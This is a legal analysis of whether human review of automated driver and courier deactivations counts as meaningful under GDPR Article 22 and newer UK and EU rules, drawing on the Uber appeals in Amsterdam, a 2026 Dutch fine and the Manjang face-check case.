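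The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them another chance to give their side. Uber did not specify in its messages what they had done wrong. A driver who receives a final decision without details cannot offer an explanation that might change a reviewer's mind.

According to WageIndicator's summary, Uber gave no examples or numbers. Uber could have described an anonymised case in which the team cleared a driver whom ERAF had flagged, or said how many flags the team received in a year and how many it rejected. If the team had rejected, for example, 180 of 1,000 flags, that would not prove that anyone had examined driver 2's case properly, but it would show that the employees sometimes disagreed with the software.

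The Court of Appeal concluded that the review was little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a group of London barristers. It therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated and overturned the District Court's finding on this point.

#### A failure of proof

The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not explained enough to show that the human role was real, but it did not establish what had happened in Kraków. Even if two employees had spent an hour carefully reviewing each driver, Uber would still have lost if it could not demonstrate this. Another platform with the same procedure and better records might win.

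This put the practical burden of proof on Uber, which had the evidence. A driver who receives a short message from Uber cannot know who opened his file or for how long, so if he had to prove that the review was nominal, he would nearly always fail, even when it was. Uber could answer these questions by checking its records and asking its staff.

BDK Advokati interprets the case to mean that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before the company decides. Uber could object that contacting the driver is not part of the test for whether a decision is solely automated. That objection has some force, because Article 22 lists the right to express a view separately, as a safeguard for automated decisions.

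On a narrower reading, which fits the law better, contact with the driver is evidence that a person really considered the case, but an employee can sometimes do that without contact. An agent who sees that a flagged selfie is a blurred picture of the right driver does not need to phone her before clearing the flag. The case for contacting her is much stronger if the agent means to uphold the flag, because she may have had surgery or lost weight, and the agent cannot learn that from the photos.

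Uber's privacy notice also appeared to contradict its lawyers' argument that two people had made the deactivation decisions. BDK Advokati reports that the notice in force at the time listed the deactivation of users found to have engaged in fraud as an example of automated decision-making. Claimants are likely to quote such a notice, but its wording does not prove that nobody reviewed a case, since the company may have written it cautiously.

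#### The case numbers

Sources give conflicting case numbers for the judgment on closed accounts. WageIndicator lists it under the European Case Law Identifier ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796. It uses the number 793 for the other Uber appeal, which dealt with access to data, the matching of drivers with passengers, and pricing.

Metikoš (2023), however, reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note in a Dutch privacy-law journal, that the court refused one driver's request, and cites paragraph 3.25 of judgment 793. This matches the case on closed accounts, in which one driver's claim failed. Because Metikoš gives an exact paragraph, 793 is probably the correct number, but anyone citing the judgment should check it in the Dutch courts' database.

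### The driver Uber had interviewed

Only driver 3's claim failed. Uber said it had held a personal interview with him before deactivating his account, and nobody disputed this. According to BDK Advokati, the Court of Appeal found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber's message had also told him what behaviour led to the decision, unlike its messages to the other three drivers.

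Uber had given the same general account of its software and protocols for all four drivers, so driver 3's case differed from the others because of evidence specific to him. Both sides agreed that the interview had taken place, and it came early enough to affect the decision. It could also have given Uber's staff information that ERAF did not have, such as a reason for an unusual trip.

An interview does not prove that a review was meaningful. An employee could read out the accusation, ignore the answer and close the account as planned. The court needed only to find real intervention plausible, and its finding does not show that the driver's answers influenced the decision. On Çapkurt's reading of SCHUFA, it would also matter how far the software's flag had determined what the employee did.

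A similar conversation about a face check would have to address the photo comparison itself. The agent might tell the courier that her selfie does not match a profile picture from 2019, ask whether her appearance has changed, and invite her to show her passport on a video call. An automatic message saying "we could not verify your identity" is not an interview, even if it carries an agent's name.

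### Human involvement and the right to an explanation

The finding about driver 3 also affected his claim for information about the software. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court of Appeal decided that this right applies only when a decision is solely automated and has significant effects. Drivers 1, 2 and 4 therefore had a right to an explanation, but driver 3 did not show that Uber had wrongly refused him one.

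Metikoš objects to this narrow reading. The English text grants the right "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22, which can be read as leaving room for other automated decisions. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered a company to give such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš also points out that an algorithm may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that the people affected still have an interest in knowing how the algorithm works.

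In a dispute over a face check, an agent might open both photos, see a low similarity score beside them and uphold the flag partly because of the score. If a court considers the agent's involvement real, the courier may lose her protection under Article 22 and, on the Amsterdam reading, her right to an explanation of the software that influenced him. The platform therefore has two reasons to claim human involvement. The courier could still ask for a copy of her personal data, but a court that accepts the platform's claim too easily will leave her with less information to challenge it.

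Where the right applied, according to Metikoš, the court required a company to disclose the factors it considered and their respective weights at an aggregated level, with enough information for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help people get around its fraud controls. The court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since Uber could protect those interests by disclosing only part of the information. Platforms could raise the same objection about a face-check threshold, but it would not justify refusing to give any explanation. However, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by the EU agency Eurofound, includes an October 2023 ruling on Uber's failure to comply.

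The Ola appeal also concerned decisions that do not close an account. According to WageIndicator, the drivers' requests included a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Metikoš reports that the court largely granted the requests across the three cases.

### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €824,990,000, and it published the decision on 21 August. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which took their complaints to CNIL. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

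PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports the authority's finding that, from 2018 to 2022, Uber used software to monitor driving behaviour and customer ratings. The software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The authority found that these decisions lacked human involvement and that Uber had not adequately told drivers about them.

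The published findings concern suspected fraud, not face checks. In Sterling's examples, the software had concluded that drivers took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. The fine therefore does not show that Uber's agents fail to review flagged selfies, but the authority's decision about suspensions is still relevant to face checks.

#### What Uber disputes

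Uber answered differently for the two practices. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. Uber did not claim in that response that a person approved each suspension before it began.

The authority's findings on fraud are compatible with what Uber told the Amsterdam courts about its risk team. The software may have suspended a driver first, and two employees may then have decided whether to close the account permanently. The fine concerns the suspensions for suspected fraud, and the 2023 appeal concerned the decisions on permanent closure.

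The Dutch authority says that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, but Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions that the authority penalised. The 2023 appeal suggests that to overturn this finding, Uber would need evidence of what employees did with individual drivers' cases.

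According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber said that it stopped its temporary fraud "waitlisting" in 2021 and its ratings-based deactivations in 2022. Its present policies include human review, but a policy introduced later does not show that anyone reviewed a driver's case in 2019. Nor would a lack of review in earlier years prove that a courier who loses her account today had no human reviewer.

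To support its view that the fine is disproportionate, Uber said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year and one of the two practices, and it excludes everyone whom the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a total.

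The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, not as an amount per driver. The fine was a little under half the GDPR maximum of 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion.

Vimal (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* that Uber has appealed. Uber is also still contesting the authority's fines from 2023 and 2024. Courts have annulled or sent back other large GDPR fines, so a court may not uphold all the findings against Uber. For now, the decision is good evidence of how the Dutch authority interprets Article 22, but weaker evidence of what a court will finally decide.

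### Locking first and reviewing later

If an immediate lock after a failed selfie check significantly affects the courier, the fine supports treating the lock itself as an automated decision, even if an agent reviews the case later.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, put the order of events plainly: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

It is less clear how long a lock has to last before its effect is significant. If a courier's selfie check fails and she passes three minutes later under a street lamp, the effect is close to that of mistyping a password. If the software locks her out at 6 p.m. and an agent restores access at 10 a.m. the next day, she loses sixteen hours in which she could have worked.

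There is no clear boundary between three minutes and sixteen hours. The published findings give no minimum duration, and Uber's description of its suspensions as "usually brief" suggests that duration could become an issue in the appeal. Taken literally, CNIL's reasoning that a blocked driver cannot earn would apply from the first minute, but the Dutch authority's own 2024 advice leaves room for small burdens. A lock that lasts until an agent becomes available will be hard to defend as trivial when the courier cannot control the wait.

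Platforms have a serious argument for locking accounts immediately. If the driver is an impostor, any delay may put passengers at risk of harm that is hard to put right, such as assault. This argument bears on whether the law should allow an automated lock, but it doesn't make the software's decision a human one. The platform would still have to fit the lock into one of Article 22's exceptions and meet the stricter conditions for biometric data.

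A platform may also be able to have a person review each flag before locking the account, without a long delay. Suppose a platform runs 100,000 selfie checks a day, 1% of them fail, and an agent needs three minutes to examine each flag. That makes 1,000 flags and 50 hours of work a day, or about seven agents working full shifts. The platform would need more agents on busy evenings to keep the wait short. These figures are invented, but a platform that says it cannot have a person review flags before it locks accounts should be able to give the real ones.

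PPC Land suggests that the analysis would have been different under the European Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22. But even under the new wording, a human review after an account was locked would not count as human involvement in the lock.

### Other recent cases

The other European decisions from 2025 and 2026 that PPC Land lists under Article 22 concern credit. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. These decisions confirm that regulators and courts apply the article to ordinary business processes, but they offer little guidance on how to judge an agent's review of a blocked account.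 The Italian authority's decision against the delivery company Foodinho is more relevant because it involved both account blocking and facial recognition.

More litigation against Uber is under way or planned. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Rechtspraak document on a collective claim from 2026, a foundation argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. These allegations do not concern blocked accounts. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action for compensation. That case could produce more evidence about individual suspensions than the authority has published.

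The table sets out the evidence in the Dutch cases and how each court or regulator responded to it.

| Evidence about human involvement | Who considered it | Did it persuade? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's description of a specialist team in which two employees had to agree | District Court, March 2021 | Yes |
| Deductions from earnings by Ola's software, with no prior human check | District Court, March 2021 | No human role to assess; the court found the decision fully automated |
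| No evidence from Uber, which did not take part in the case | District Court, 2021 default judgment | The drivers won, but nobody tested Uber's account |
| Two employees, plus protocols telling them to consider other facts | Court of Appeal, April 2023, drivers 1, 2 and 4 | No; Uber did not show the employees' qualifications, their influence on the decisions, or any examples or numbers |
| No sign that Uber had contacted the driver before closing the account | Court of Appeal, April 2023, drivers 1, 2 and 4 | It counted against Uber |
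| An undisputed personal interview before the account closed | Court of Appeal, April 2023, driver 3 | Yes |
| Uber's statement that people reviewed fraud cases before permanent deactivation | Dutch data protection authority, August 2026 | It did not save the earlier automatic suspensions; appeal pending |
| Uber's denial that it ever automated permanent deactivations | Dutch data protection authority, August 2026 | No, for drivers with low ratings; appeal pending |

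## Newer rules on human decisions in the UK and in platform work

The drivers in the Dutch cases had to base their claims on the word "solely" in Article 22. Two newer laws deal with the human role more directly. Since February 2026, the UK has let companies make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as the people affected can challenge them afterwards. The EU's rules for platform work instead require a human to make every decision to block or close a worker's account.

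### What the UK changed

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still applies to an account closed in January 2026.

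Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" used to come from guidelines but is now in the statute, so a UK platform can no longer argue that any human click is enough. Parliament did not define the word. The only factor it requires to be considered is how far the decision relies on profiling, which matters little when software compares two photos. Article 22D lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

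The old prohibition no longer applies to most decisions. Erskine-Fox's article describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Article 22C requires the three safeguards from the old Article 22, plus information about the decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are involved.

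A UK platform may therefore let software remove a driver for low ratings before anyone reviews the case, if the platform has a legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. The Dutch authority fined Uber partly for removing drivers in this way.

### Why a face match is still restricted

Under Article 22B, a company still may not take a solely automated significant decision based "entirely or partly" on processing special category data unless it meets one of two conditions. Special category data are the sensitive data covered by Article 9, including the biometric data in a face check.

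A decision to terminate an account is still based "partly" on biometric processing if the platform combines a failed selfie match with a new phone and an unusual login location. The same applies when a platform, like Stuart, receives only a pass or fail from its supplier, because the article covers the processing behind the decision, whoever carries it out.

The first condition is explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision. In the example above, the courier would have to consent to the use of her phone and location data as well as the selfie comparison. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to take particular care when they make consent a condition of their service or have power over the person (ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?*). This raises the same doubt as under Article 22 about whether a courier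 can consent freely.

The second condition requires both that the decision be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and that the processing be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026; ADM means automated decision-making), automation need not be absolutely essential to the contract, but there must be no other reasonable or less intrusive way to achieve the same result. Having an agent examine the photos before the account closes is an obvious alternative.

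The ICO is more generous about legal authority. It does not require legislation to mention automated decisions, and gives the example of a financial firm with a legal duty to detect and prevent crime. A platform with a legal duty to check who works through it could make a similar argument. It would still need to meet one of 23 substantial public interest conditions, most likely the one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* describes these conditions as narrowly drawn, and some of them require an organisation to justify why it cannot ask for consent. Couriers also have a good factual reply, since they may send substitutes in the UK and a different face behind an account is therefore not in itself evidence of an unlawful act.

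The reform therefore changed little for terminations based on a face match. The platform must still carry out a real review beforehand or meet conditions close to those in the old Article 22. But because the rule for other terminations is less strict, the platform has a reason to record a different ground. If the notice gives "breach of terms" as the ground and does not mention the selfie, the courier may lose the protection of the stricter rule unless she can show that the face check contributed.

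### How the ICO judges human involvement

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) largely repeats the Working Party's criteria for reviewers, and adds that they should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO is more specific than the Working Party about coverage, timing and records. The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. If agents examine one flag in twenty before termination, the other nineteen terminations are solely automated. The human involvement must also come before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The company should keep a record of how the person was involved, which Uber lacked in the Amsterdam appeal.

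In its draft, the ICO treats an outcome that depends on analysing personal information as a decision. This appears to cover a similarity threshold, because the software has to analyse the courier's face to produce a score. A platform might argue that a person chose the threshold of 0.80 and the software only applies it, since the ICO also says that software which merely applies a rule set by a human may not be making a decision. But the ICO's example is a shop's system that rejects a type of payment card the shop has chosen not to accept, and that system can simply read the card type. The ICO adds that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before any individual case.

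The draft is also relevant to temporary locks. The ICO gives an automatic freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud as an example of a potentially significant decision. A locked courier account has a similar effect on income. If a company cannot reliably tell who will suffer significant effects, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

The ICO's example of a human decision is less demanding. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement without saying whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or checked that the clock was right. The example would be a poor analogy for a platform to cite in defence of an agent who opens a file and confirms a facial recognition flag. Comparing two unfamiliar faces takes far more skill than reading a list of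 arrival times, and the agent would still have to meet the ICO's criteria.

When a courier asks for human intervention after an automated decision, the company must respond within one month, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The company can take two more months if the request is complex, so a courier who has lost their account could wait three months for an answer.

#### Inconsistent practice

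In the draft impact assessment published with its guidance, the ICO concludes that oversight varies widely (ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026)). It cites a government survey of companies that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. If the 67% are part of the 84%, about one company in six checks outputs only lightly. The survey covers AI in general, including many uses that do not involve decisions about people. The companies were also describing their own procedures, and that kind of evidence did not persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

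In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement. That may be too charitable, since the label shows only how a company sees its own software. But the legal directory Chambers reports that when the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, it found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A platform could make the same mistake about its face checks.

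#### Still a draft

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, written in August, gave that summer as the expected date for the final guidance. But on 13 November, the contents list of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

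The regulator plans to keep its earlier guidance in place until the new version is final. For now, platforms have final guidance on an article that Parliament has replaced, but only a draft on the articles now in force. A statutory code of practice is due later, probably in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

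### Platform work in the EU

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, including ride-hailing and delivery. Many of its employment rights apply only to employees, but its rules on human decisions also protect self-employed people.

Under Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". There is no exception for contracts or consent, and the worker does not have to prove a significant effect. The recitals define "restricting" as any limitation on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access. A lock that lasts one evening therefore counts, which settles much of the argument about duration that arises under Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform that now locks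 accounts first and reviews them later would have to review them first.

The rules are less clear about the minutes after a failed selfie. If the app keeps the courier offline until she takes another photo, it limits her ability to work without a human decision. Yet the recitals accept one-to-one face verification, which would achieve little if a person who failed could start work anyway. A sensible reading would treat a retry that the courier can complete herself as an unfinished login, and a lock that only the platform can lift as a restriction. Platforms worried about impostors could still refuse to open a session without a match, but they would need reviewers on duty at night and at weekends to decide what happens next.

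Article 10(5) also omits the word "meaningful", so a platform might argue that an agent who clicks "confirm" has taken the decision. That reading would make the new rule weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which courts already disregard nominal review, although the recitals present the rule as an addition to the GDPR. Article 10(2) supports the stricter reading because it requires enough staff for effective oversight, and the people in charge of it must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions.

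Those people are also protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. An agent who loses a bonus because he cleared too many flags could rely on this protection. The GDPR has no equivalent rule for ordinary reviewers. However, Article 10(2) refers to staff who oversee and evaluate the effects of automated decisions. A platform could claim that agents who handle individual flags do a different job, so it would help if national laws named them.

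#### Reasons and review

The right to an explanation in Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system took or merely supported. A person's involvement therefore no longer removes the right, as it did in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling on the driver Uber had interviewed. A courier whose account is restricted, suspended or terminated must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She must also be able to discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so.

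She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadlines are poorly coordinated, because the two weeks for correcting the decision start when it is made, while the two weeks for replying start when she requests the review. A courier who requests a review on day 10 may get her answer on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

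Article 11 excludes some people whom Article 10 protects, namely "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online intermediaries. These are broadly people who use such a service to sell goods or services to consumers in a professional capacity. Some self-employed drivers may be business users. They would keep the right to a human decision but would have to rely on the earlier regulation or the GDPR for reasons and a review.

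Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. A courier could therefore ask for the reviewer's log and the two photos without first proving that the review was nominal. Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can also lead to fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

#### Verification allowed, identification banned

Under Article 7(1)(f), a platform may not use automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing her biometric data with those of people in a database. According to the recitals, this bans one-to-many identification, but one-to-one verification remains possible where the GDPR or other law allows it.

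The selfie check can therefore continue, but a face search for duplicate or banned accounts appears to be unlawful. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, so it also covers screening new applicants against photos from deactivated accounts. Human review doesn't make the search lawful, because even a careful agent would be examining a match that the platform had no right to look for. Checking whether a courier also holds a banned account means comparing her with many other people, which is hard to reconcile with the recitals even if the platform argues that it already knows who she is and only wants to know whether her face appears elsewhere.

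The recitals also state that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their personal data, because workers often cannot refuse without harming their position. For couriers in the EU, this undermines the one fairly workable route to automated termination under Article 22, which was explicit consent alongside a genuine human alternative. It also means that the selfie verification that remains lawful needs another basis under Article 9, probably in national law. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but regulators and judges use them to interpret the text.

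#### Which countries have met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on an EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

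Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) counted three countries in late November, not including Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now start infringement proceedings, which may lead to fines. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes a researcher at the European trade unions' institute who warns that some national changes could reduce workers' protection.

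A courier generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Judges should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, but a German courier whose account an algorithm closed in December 2026 would still rely mainly on Article 22.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

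The Act's biometric heading excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be, so a selfie check is not high-risk under that heading. The employment heading covers systems intended for decisions about ending work-related contracts, and the recitals extend this to people who work through platforms. Software that terminates a worker's account after a failed match, or recommends doing so, is therefore probably high-risk, though a general matching tool sold to both banks and platforms probably is not. The July 2026 omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027.

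Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, which works without the person's active involvement. A courier who takes her own selfie is actively involved, so she probably cannot rely on this rule.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online intermediaries, gives users a right to complain when an online platform suspends or terminates their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone. This can help someone locked out of a dating app or marketplace over a suspected fake profile. It may not help a courier, because the Act defines online platforms as services that store users' information and disseminate it to the public, and a delivery company's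 app for couriers may not do that. The article also lets platforms leave the original suspension to software.

### One courier under each law

Suppose a platform terminates a courier's account after a failed selfie check.

| Law | Must a person be involved? | When? | With what powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception and the biometric conditions apply | Before the termination; on request afterwards if it was lawfully automated | To change the outcome |
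| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, unless she gave explicit consent, or a contract or legal ground and a substantial public interest condition apply | Before the termination; on request afterwards if it was lawfully automated | To alter the decision, under the ICO's draft |
| Platform Work Directive, where national law has adopted it | Yes, without exception | Before any restriction, suspension or termination; again on request, unless she is a business user | To take the decision; overseers can override the software and have protection from reprisals |
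| AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 | Only if the system is high-risk; a person must then be able to oversee it | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Only if the Act covers the service and she complains | After the termination | To supervise the decision on her complaint, which can restore the account |

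## Disputes over failed face checks

The most detailed public record of a failed face check comes from the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, which began before the UK reform and the Platform Work Directive. Manjang, a Black courier of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. Uber removed him from the app in April 2021. He claimed race discrimination, and the two sides settled in March 2024.

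No tribunal ruled on whether Uber had discriminated against the Uber Eats driver. The tribunal decided only that his claim could go ahead. HR Magazine's *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks* wrongly reports that a tribunal found the checks racially discriminatory. The tribunal's decisions are still useful because they give Uber's account of its human review in far more detail than the company's public statements do.

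### Three explanations in fourteen hours

When Manjang started, the app did not regularly ask couriers for selfies, according to BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. By April 2021 he was complaining that it asked him for them several times a day.

Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out the messages between Uber and Manjang. At 9.13 p.m. on 30 April, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account "on multiple occasions". Shortly before midnight, it told him that he had failed a facial recognition check. Manjang replied that he had not shared his account and that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist". At 8.58 the next morning, Uber blamed "continued mismatches", and he asked for a person to look at the photos. Two hours later, an agent called Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate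 and upheld the removal, now citing repeated flagging for improper use of the app.

Manjang brought his claim on 1 October 2021. He alleged indirect discrimination (a practice that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at an unjustified disadvantage), harassment, and victimisation (treating someone badly because they complained of discrimination). Uber had already restored his account on 16 September, 139 days after closing it, but had not messaged him to say so.

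### What Uber told the tribunal

Uber argued in its defence that its software had never rejected Manjang's face. He completed 43 selfie checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed them all, but failed one of the seven for which he chose human reviewers, on 1 December 2020. Under Uber's procedure for human review, three specialists looked at each selfie, and it failed if at least two decided that it did not match the profile photo.

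Uber then asked Manjang to register a substitute, as if someone else had taken the selfie. He did not register one, and Uber recorded a first verification failure.

The rest of the explanation emerged only later, in Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). An Uber algorithm called Bounce detected when a courier's device changed and the login times and locations suggested that more than one person was using the account. Another rule, McFly, closed an account after four Bounce events if the courier had previously failed a selfie check. Uber said that Manjang's account met both conditions in late April.

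| Date | What happened, on Uber's account | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2020 | Manjang failed a selfie check | At least two of three human reviewers |
| 28–29 April 2021 | Four login attempts looked suspicious | Software |
| 30 April 2021 | Uber closed the account | The McFly rule, which counted the December failure |
| 1 May 2021 | Uber rejected his complaint | Support staff without access to the face-check records |
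| 16 September 2021 | Uber restored the account | Staff who could not confirm the December failure |

When Uber reconsidered the case, the December selfie was no longer available for privacy reasons, so staff could not confirm that it had failed to match. Uber later recovered the photo and concluded that it was dark but probably showed Manjang.

### What follows if Uber was right

If this account is true, people made the original mistake without any influence from software. Manjang had chosen a human check, so the reviewers had no machine verdict to override. Reluctance to overrule software therefore cannot explain the December failure. James Farrar, who led a campaign group for app workers, had warned of that reluctance in 2021, saying that "it takes a brave human being to override the machine", as Biometric Update reported.

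Having three reviewers did not help either, possibly because the photo was dark. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects 10% of genuine selfies. At least two of the three will then reject a given genuine selfie only 2.8% of the time. But if a photo is so dark that each reviewer has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least two will do so is about 65%. A majority vote makes a wrong result more likely when most reviewers are likely to be wrong, so asking for a better photo would have protected Manjang more than adding reviewers.

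By this account, no human reviewed the removal itself. Uber argued that the McFly rule was not fully automated, because a person had checked the selfie or, at least, the courier could always choose a human check. But the December reviewers had judged one photo. They could not have considered login attempts made five months later, and nobody had asked them whether Manjang should lose his account. Their check therefore does not meet the Working Party's test for human involvement in the removal.

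Uber publicly promised at least two human reviews before any decision to remove a driver. That promise could still be literally true, because two people had looked at a selfie before the removal.

Manjang's complaint was his last chance of a real review, and Uber accepted that it had mishandled the complaint. Two levels of support staff dealt with his messages, but neither passed them to the Incident Response Team, which should have reviewed the case. Uber called this human error. It also told the tribunal that it could not determine what review, if any, took place before Ken replied. Ken was human, and he told Manjang that Uber had reviewed the account, but Uber had no evidence that anyone had compared the photos.

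Uber repeated in 2024 that "automated facial verification was not the reason" for Manjang's loss of access, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Uber Eats driver receives payout discriminatory AI facial recognition checks*. This denial leaves open the possibility that people failed his selfie and an automated rule then closed his account. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the British regulator that helped to fund his case, described a similar sequence of a failed recognition check followed by an automated process in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*.

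In the same 2024 statement, Uber said that its check "includes robust human review". It had used almost identical words about another driver's claim in October 2021, according to Law Society Gazette's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). Between the two statements, it admitted to the tribunal that its reviewers had probably rejected a genuine photo and that his complaint never reached the right team.

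### Why the tribunal never tested the review

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, ending it without a trial, because it had no reasonable prospect of success. If the tribunal refused, Uber wanted Manjang to pay a £1,000 deposit to continue. Its main evidence was a log called Safety Lens, which recorded the result of each selfie check and whether a person or software had carried it out. Uber argued that the log settled the matter because it showed no failed software check.

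Manjang's lawyers replied that the log left out attempts the app had rejected before asking him for another selfie. Uber's witness, Carlo Bruschetti, said that in those cases the check had simply not worked, and that such failures could not lead to deactivation. The lawyers also pointed out that the log did not explain why Uber had told Manjang about "continued mismatches".

Employment Judge Frazer refused to strike out the claim in July 2022. She called the log "only one piece of the puzzle" and noted that she had seen neither documents about the suspicious logins nor Uber's written policies. After a second hearing in September 2023, she largely confirmed her decision. She described the deactivation as automated, but left for trial the question of how far human or automated face checks had contributed to it. Her description is not a final finding that Uber broke the law.

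After Uber blamed human reviewers, Manjang amended his discrimination claim to argue, as an alternative, that human checks also disadvantaged Black couriers, especially if reviewers had no training in racial bias. Uber objected that he was contradicting himself, since he had first blamed the software. The judge allowed the amendment because Manjang was responding to an explanation that Uber had given only after he sued.

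In February 2022, his lawyers had asked Uber for the evidence that could have tested this argument: the pass rates for human and software checks, details of the reviewers' training and ethnic backgrounds, and the names of the people who decided to close and restore the account. They considered Uber's answers selective. Uber also claimed legal privilege over the circumstances in which it restored the account.

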